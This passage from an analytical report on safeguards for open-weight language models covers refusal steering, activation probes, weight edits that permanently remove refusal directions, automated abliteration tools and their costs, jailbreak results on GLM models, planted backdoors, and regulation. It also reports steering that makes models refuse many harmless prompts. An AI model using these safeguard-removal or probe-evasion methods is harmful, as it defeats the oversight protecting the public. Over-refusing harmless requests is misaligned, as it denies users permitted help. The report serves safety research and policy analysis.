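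The main test is therefore how much data it takes to teach the model the missing material. Sheshadri and colleagues recovered much of an unlearned model's score with two training examples. Two examples could not have contained the answers to a test of 1,000 questions, so the model must already have had the knowledge. If filtering has worked, an attacker should need far more data, because the model has to learn the subject rather than recover it.

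*TamperBench* covered only defences based on refusal, so its poor results are not evidence against filtering pretraining data. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require eliminating harmful knowledge rather than relying on refusals. That seems right for dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as some biological weapons. Removing knowledge would do little to prevent fraud or harassment, because a model can help with those using ordinary language skills. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer cannot use it to repair a finished model.

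### Steering a model towards refusal

A developer can also use a search's results without retraining, by amplifying a feature that makes the model refuse. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for such a feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. They recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused one harmful request, which gave them fewer than 100 candidates. They then amplified candidates on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

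The table compares steering at two strengths to a simple instruction to consider safety before answering. The first two columns show results on Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The third gives the average success rate of a jailbreak that works over several turns.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Multi-turn attack success | MMLU | School mathematics |
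|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 6% | 56% | 69% | 83% |
| Safety instruction | 70% | 18% | 29% | 68% | 84% |
| Weaker steering | 91% | 41% | 43% | 59% | 70% |
| Stronger steering | 96% | 68% | 33% | 36% | 36% |

Steering greatly increased refusals of single harmful prompts, but it also lowered scores on general ability tests. The stronger setting more than halved the score in school mathematics. The model never refused a question in these tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. A written instruction worked better than steering against the multi-turn attack and left general ability almost unchanged.

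The tests used prompts, not internal attacks. An attacker who controls the model's activations could switch the steering off, so this defence makes sense only where the developer runs the model.

### When is access to the internals worth having?

Studies of steering usually compare one steering method with another, but Guan, Chen and Pan (*When Do Model Internals Help?*, September 2026) compared three steering methods with DPO, using the same number of training examples for each. They attacked three models with two fixed jailbreaks. One jailbreak succeeded on 41% of requests without a defence, 3% after DPO and 31% with the best steering method, flow-based steering. Contrastive activation addition, the common difference-in-means method, had almost no effect.

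DPO's advantage shrank when the researchers retrained the models on harmless instructions. The same jailbreak then succeeded on 44% of requests to the DPO models, compared with 60% for flow-based steering and 74% without a defence. Steering was most competitive with small, carefully filtered sets of training examples, where the flow-based method sometimes matched or beat DPO.

Reading the activations was more useful than changing them. Guan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful answers while a model was still generating them. The best probe caught 91% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The best text monitor, a separate language model, caught 95% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. But the text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation, because the probe reused activations the model had already produced.

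The probe could also make up for training that had worn off. After a 14-billion-parameter DPO model was retrained on harmless data, jailbreaks succeeded on an average of 50% of requests. Blocking the answers that the probe flagged reduced this to 4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11% to 12%. The probe did not save computation in this experiment, because its activations came from running the answers through a separate 32-billion-parameter model.

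None of the jailbreaks was adapted to evade the probe. Brugere and colleagues cite research showing that activations can change enough to evade such detectors while the model's behaviour stays the same. Their own defence, INSEP, relies on a similar effect, making harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along one direction while preserving refusals. A developer who combined INSEP with a probe would need to check that the training had not made the probe less accurate.

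## What does this mean for models whose weights anyone can download?

A monitor that reads a model's activations protects the public only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the monitor and any filter, and run the searches described so far on their own machines as often as they can afford.

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, improve the safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who uses the model, or withdraw it. These losses are permanent, because people can copy the weights and run them in private. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it. A weakness in an open-weight model therefore stays useful to attackers for as long as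 the model is worth using.

### Making an edit permanent

Changing activations normally requires software that steps in at every token. To remove a direction, an attacker can edit the weights once instead. Suppose a component multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Removing the direction r̂ from that result gives

Wz − r̂(r̂ᵀWz) = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)z

so the edited matrix W − r̂r̂ᵀW has the same effect on every input. If every component that writes to the stream has this edit, none of them can write along r̂. The edited model is the same size as the original, runs at the same speed and works in ordinary software. A fixed steering vector is also easy to make permanent, as a constant added at one layer. Clamping an SAE feature is harder, because the size of the change depends on the feature's current level, which the software has to compute each time.

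Only one person has to edit the model, since everyone else can download the edited copy. Young (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* that such copies were public before the study began.

### What automated removal costs

Public tools now automate the removal of refusals. The more elaborate ones generally try many edits to the model and look for one that leaves few refusals and changes ordinary behaviour little. This is the search objective described at the start of the report, and people can run these tools without understanding activations.

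Young compared four tools for removing refusals on 16 models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters. Three make a single edit by a fixed recipe, and the fourth searches for a good edit. The fastest tool took about two minutes per model, and the searching tool took between 33 and 109 minutes. Both ran on data-centre GPUs, which rent for a few dollars an hour, so the computing cost for a model of this size is negligible.

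Young counted the remaining refusals for only eight models, all edited by the searching tool. The edited models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, and six refused 25 or fewer. These counts are probably too high. The check looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal", so it counted an answer as a refusal if the model gave a warning and then complied. On a separate set of 900 answers, the word check rated 72% as non-refusals and a trained classifier rated 96%. Neither method measured whether the answers were accurate or useful.

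Zephyr 7B was the model with only two refusals left. It may have refused very little to begin with, because its developers had deliberately removed safety-related alignment from its training data. Young instead takes the result as a sign that Zephyr's training method makes refusals easy to remove.

Young also found a correlation of 0.87 between the number of refusals left and the change in ordinary behaviour, measured by KL divergence. This is mostly due to two models, Qwen2.5 7B and StableLM 2 12B, which had 42 and 54 refusals left and divergences of about 1.6. Among the other six models, where the divergence was at most 0.32, the correlation is only about 0.3. Qwen2.5 7B's remaining refusals may be due to a poor fit between the tool and the model rather than robustness, since Reblitz-Richardson removed every refusal from the same model on a different test set.

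To measure the loss of ability, Young had complete before-and-after scores for three models. General knowledge fell by less than a point on average with each tool. School mathematics was more sensitive:

| Model | Original | After the searching tool | After two single-edit tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% and 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% and 48.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% and 70.5% |

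The 19-point loss in Yi is far too large to be chance, but most of the other differences are within the margin of error. Young concludes that the single-edit tools preserve ability better, but did not report how many refusals they removed. Even a tool that left the model unchanged would preserve all its ability. The table shows that removing refusals can damage a model, but without refusal counts for every tool, we can't tell which method does the least damage for a given reduction in refusals.

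The leading open-weight models are much larger than any that Young tested. GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a criminal group could afford it.

### How far behind are these models?

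Removing a model's refusals matters more if the model can do something dangerous. The most capable models are still closed, so one way to judge the stakes is by how long open-weight models take to match them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

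The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, an October 2026 analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry reached that figure for GLM-5.3. A few months earlier, AISI had found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, lagged by four months on narrow cyber tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

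These lags depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models trail. A lag measured between release dates also leaves out any time a closed developer had the ability privately before releasing it.

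GLM-5.3 also shows how soon after a restricted release a model with similar cyberattack abilities can become public. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, so it gave access only to selected defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later. In Anthropic's tests, as Vonk reports them, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known bugs in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

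Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

### Who is using them?

Most people who download these models have no interest in attacking anything. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons for adoption. It also finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at a competitive price and performance. (Amazon released Ergo's weights eleven days later.)

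IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

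The chairmen also warn that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A company that has a model's weights can search its activations for hidden behaviour without asking the developer, but it is uncertain how well this would work. Mack and Turner's search missed the subtlest of the backdoors they had planted, and a hostile developer would probably plant a subtle one.

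### What do developers test before release?

An attacker can tamper with an open-weight model, so testing only the published version will understate the risk. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a tougher test that OpenAI ran before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Acting as a well-resourced attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing, then to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks with web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on hacking exercises. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had already rated below its threshold for high risk.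 In biology, they were slightly more capable than existing open-weight models on some tests. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

When anyone can download a model's weights, its developer learns much more by assuming the refusals will fail and measuring what an attacker would gain than by checking whether they hold up. The developer has little need to search the activations for this, because it can train away the refusals itself or test a version from before refusal training. An internal search is more useful for estimating how much money and skill an outsider would need to get past the refusals.

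However, if developers compare each new model only with those already available, every release can pass by being slightly more dangerous than the last, and after ten releases the total increase may be large. The result can also become outdated as attackers get better training data, better tools and cheaper computing, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 differently. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and worked with vetted security partners during that time. The delay may have given those partners a head start, but it did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards in 64% to 100%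 of simulated tests. They found that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding about GLM-5.3 fits what government testers had seen in the previous model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. The safeguard tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cover only prompt attacks and don't include a version of the model with its refusals removed. CAISI acknowledges this and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. But it had the weights, so it could also have tested a tampered version. The time and cost that Young measured for smaller models suggest that this would have added little work.

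### What do the rules ask?

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they are classed as posing systemic risk, which generally means they were trained with the most computing power. Providers of systemic-risk models must carry out adversarial testing. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the safeguards on these models should also be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and providers should take into account how the model is released.

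Read strictly, this standard is hard for open-weight models to meet. Every defended model in the TamperBench tests failed against at least one form of tampering, so a developer could hardly claim that refusal training alone is robust to fine-tuning. The developer would have a better case if it could show, as OpenAI tried to do, that the model has little dangerous ability for an attacker to uncover.

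The rules also place few obligations on the person who removes the refusals. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a direction uses a tiny fraction of that. General criminal law still applies to what the person then does with the model.

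American guidance has been looser. In a nonbinding 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for the time being. In a January 2025 draft, also nonbinding, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asks developers to consider their release plans when they assess a model's potential for misuse, because publishing the weights severely limits what they can do afterwards.

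The House chairmen focus on where a model comes from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their fear that removing Chinese models after widespread adoption would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives. This could reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden behaviour, but it would not make refusals harder to remove. An American open-weight model built the same way would have the same weakness, and attackers could keep using the Chinese ones.

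### Is refusal training still worth having?

AISI writes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and Young calls such training a speed bump if anyone with a tutorial can remove it. Against a determined attacker who has the weights, Kuo and colleagues are right to rely instead on the model lacking harmful knowledge.

However, the person who holds the weights is often not the attacker. When a guest writes to Airbnb's assistant, Airbnb has the weights and wants the safeguards to work, while the guest can only send text. A company in this position benefits from a model that refuses harmful requests and ignores malicious instructions hidden in a document. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks using such hidden instructions hijacked GLM-5.2, although attacks tailored to the model did better. Refusal training also stops people who would misuse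 a model on impulse but wouldn't look for an edited copy. The number of such people is unknown.

A more basic problem is that there may be little refusal to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious cybersecurity requests, probably because each of the 30 requests stated a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused none of the ten technical exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating such a purpose. An attacker could get help with such tasks by leaving out the purpose, without searching the model's activations.

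Better refusal training would not easily fix this, because security professionals make many of the same requests for good reasons. Filtering the training data suits dangers that depend on specialised facts, but it has a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is largely the ability to read and write code.

### Should researchers publish attacks and tools?

Almost every experiment in this report used open-weight models, and many used published SAEs. AISI says that some of its safety research depends on access to weights. The best argument for openness is that it lets people outside the leading laboratories check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

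Young defends publication with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The principle helps show why refusal training in an open-weight model is not a security barrier, since the model has no secret key. But it is a weaker argument for publishing attacks. Researchers who disclose a flaw in ordinary software usually expect the vendor to send users a fix, but nobody can send a fix to every copy of a downloaded model. Attackers can therefore use a published attack on the current model at once, while defenders don't benefit from the disclosure until the next model.

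Young also argues that comparing existing tools gives an attacker no new capability, because the tools and edited models were already public. This is mostly convincing, but Young describes the findings as evidence-based criteria for choosing a tool, and a malicious user can apply those criteria just as well as a researcher can. Young also released edited copies of some models, which help someone without technical skill much more than a paper does but add little for a researcher who could make them. The case for publishing therefore seems strongest for measurements and explanations of why a safeguard failed, and weakest for ready-to-use models with their refusals removed.

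A related dispute is whether restricting access helps defenders at all. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that attackers can now run near-frontier open-weight models in secret while most defenders have been denied the best closed one. Saxe expects a black market to develop around these open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues grant that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems, but think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

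There is still little real-world evidence of harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that more than a month after the model's release, the researcher Nathan Lambert found nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. His finding counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. An attacker who runs a model privately also leaves no record with any AI company, so investigators may be unable to tell whether a model helped, or which one.

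### Steering as a service

Some companies let customers steer a model without giving them its weights. These customers can do some of what a person with the weights can do, but the company keeps control of everything else. It can filter the final text, record what customers do, limit the strength of steering, remove a feature from the menu or close an account.

Blocking features whose labels sound dangerous would have missed the "brand identity" feature that Korznikov and colleagues tried on Goodfire's service. Limiting the steering strength would help only if the company set the limit below the default that the researchers used. A filter that checks the finished answer is more promising because it doesn't depend on which feature the customer chose. A probe applied to the steered model's activations could be less reliable because steering shifts them. The company could avoid this problem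 by running the finished text through an unsteered copy of the model and applying the probe there.

How much the service adds to the risk depends on whether the underlying model is open. If it is, as with the Llama models that Goodfire offered, an attacker can download the model, search it in private, and use the service only to run the feature that worked. But the attacker could also run the model at home, so the service mainly saves them the cost of a computer. With a closed model, the attacker has to search on the company's servers. A search like Korznikov and colleagues' would send 100,000 harmful requests, which the company would almost certainly notice, though a patient attacker could spread a smaller search over many accounts.

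Offering steering on a closed model therefore creates a new risk, but the company can monitor how steering is used and withdraw access. The company could also offer it first to vetted researchers instead of the public, which would let them run internal searches on the most capable models.
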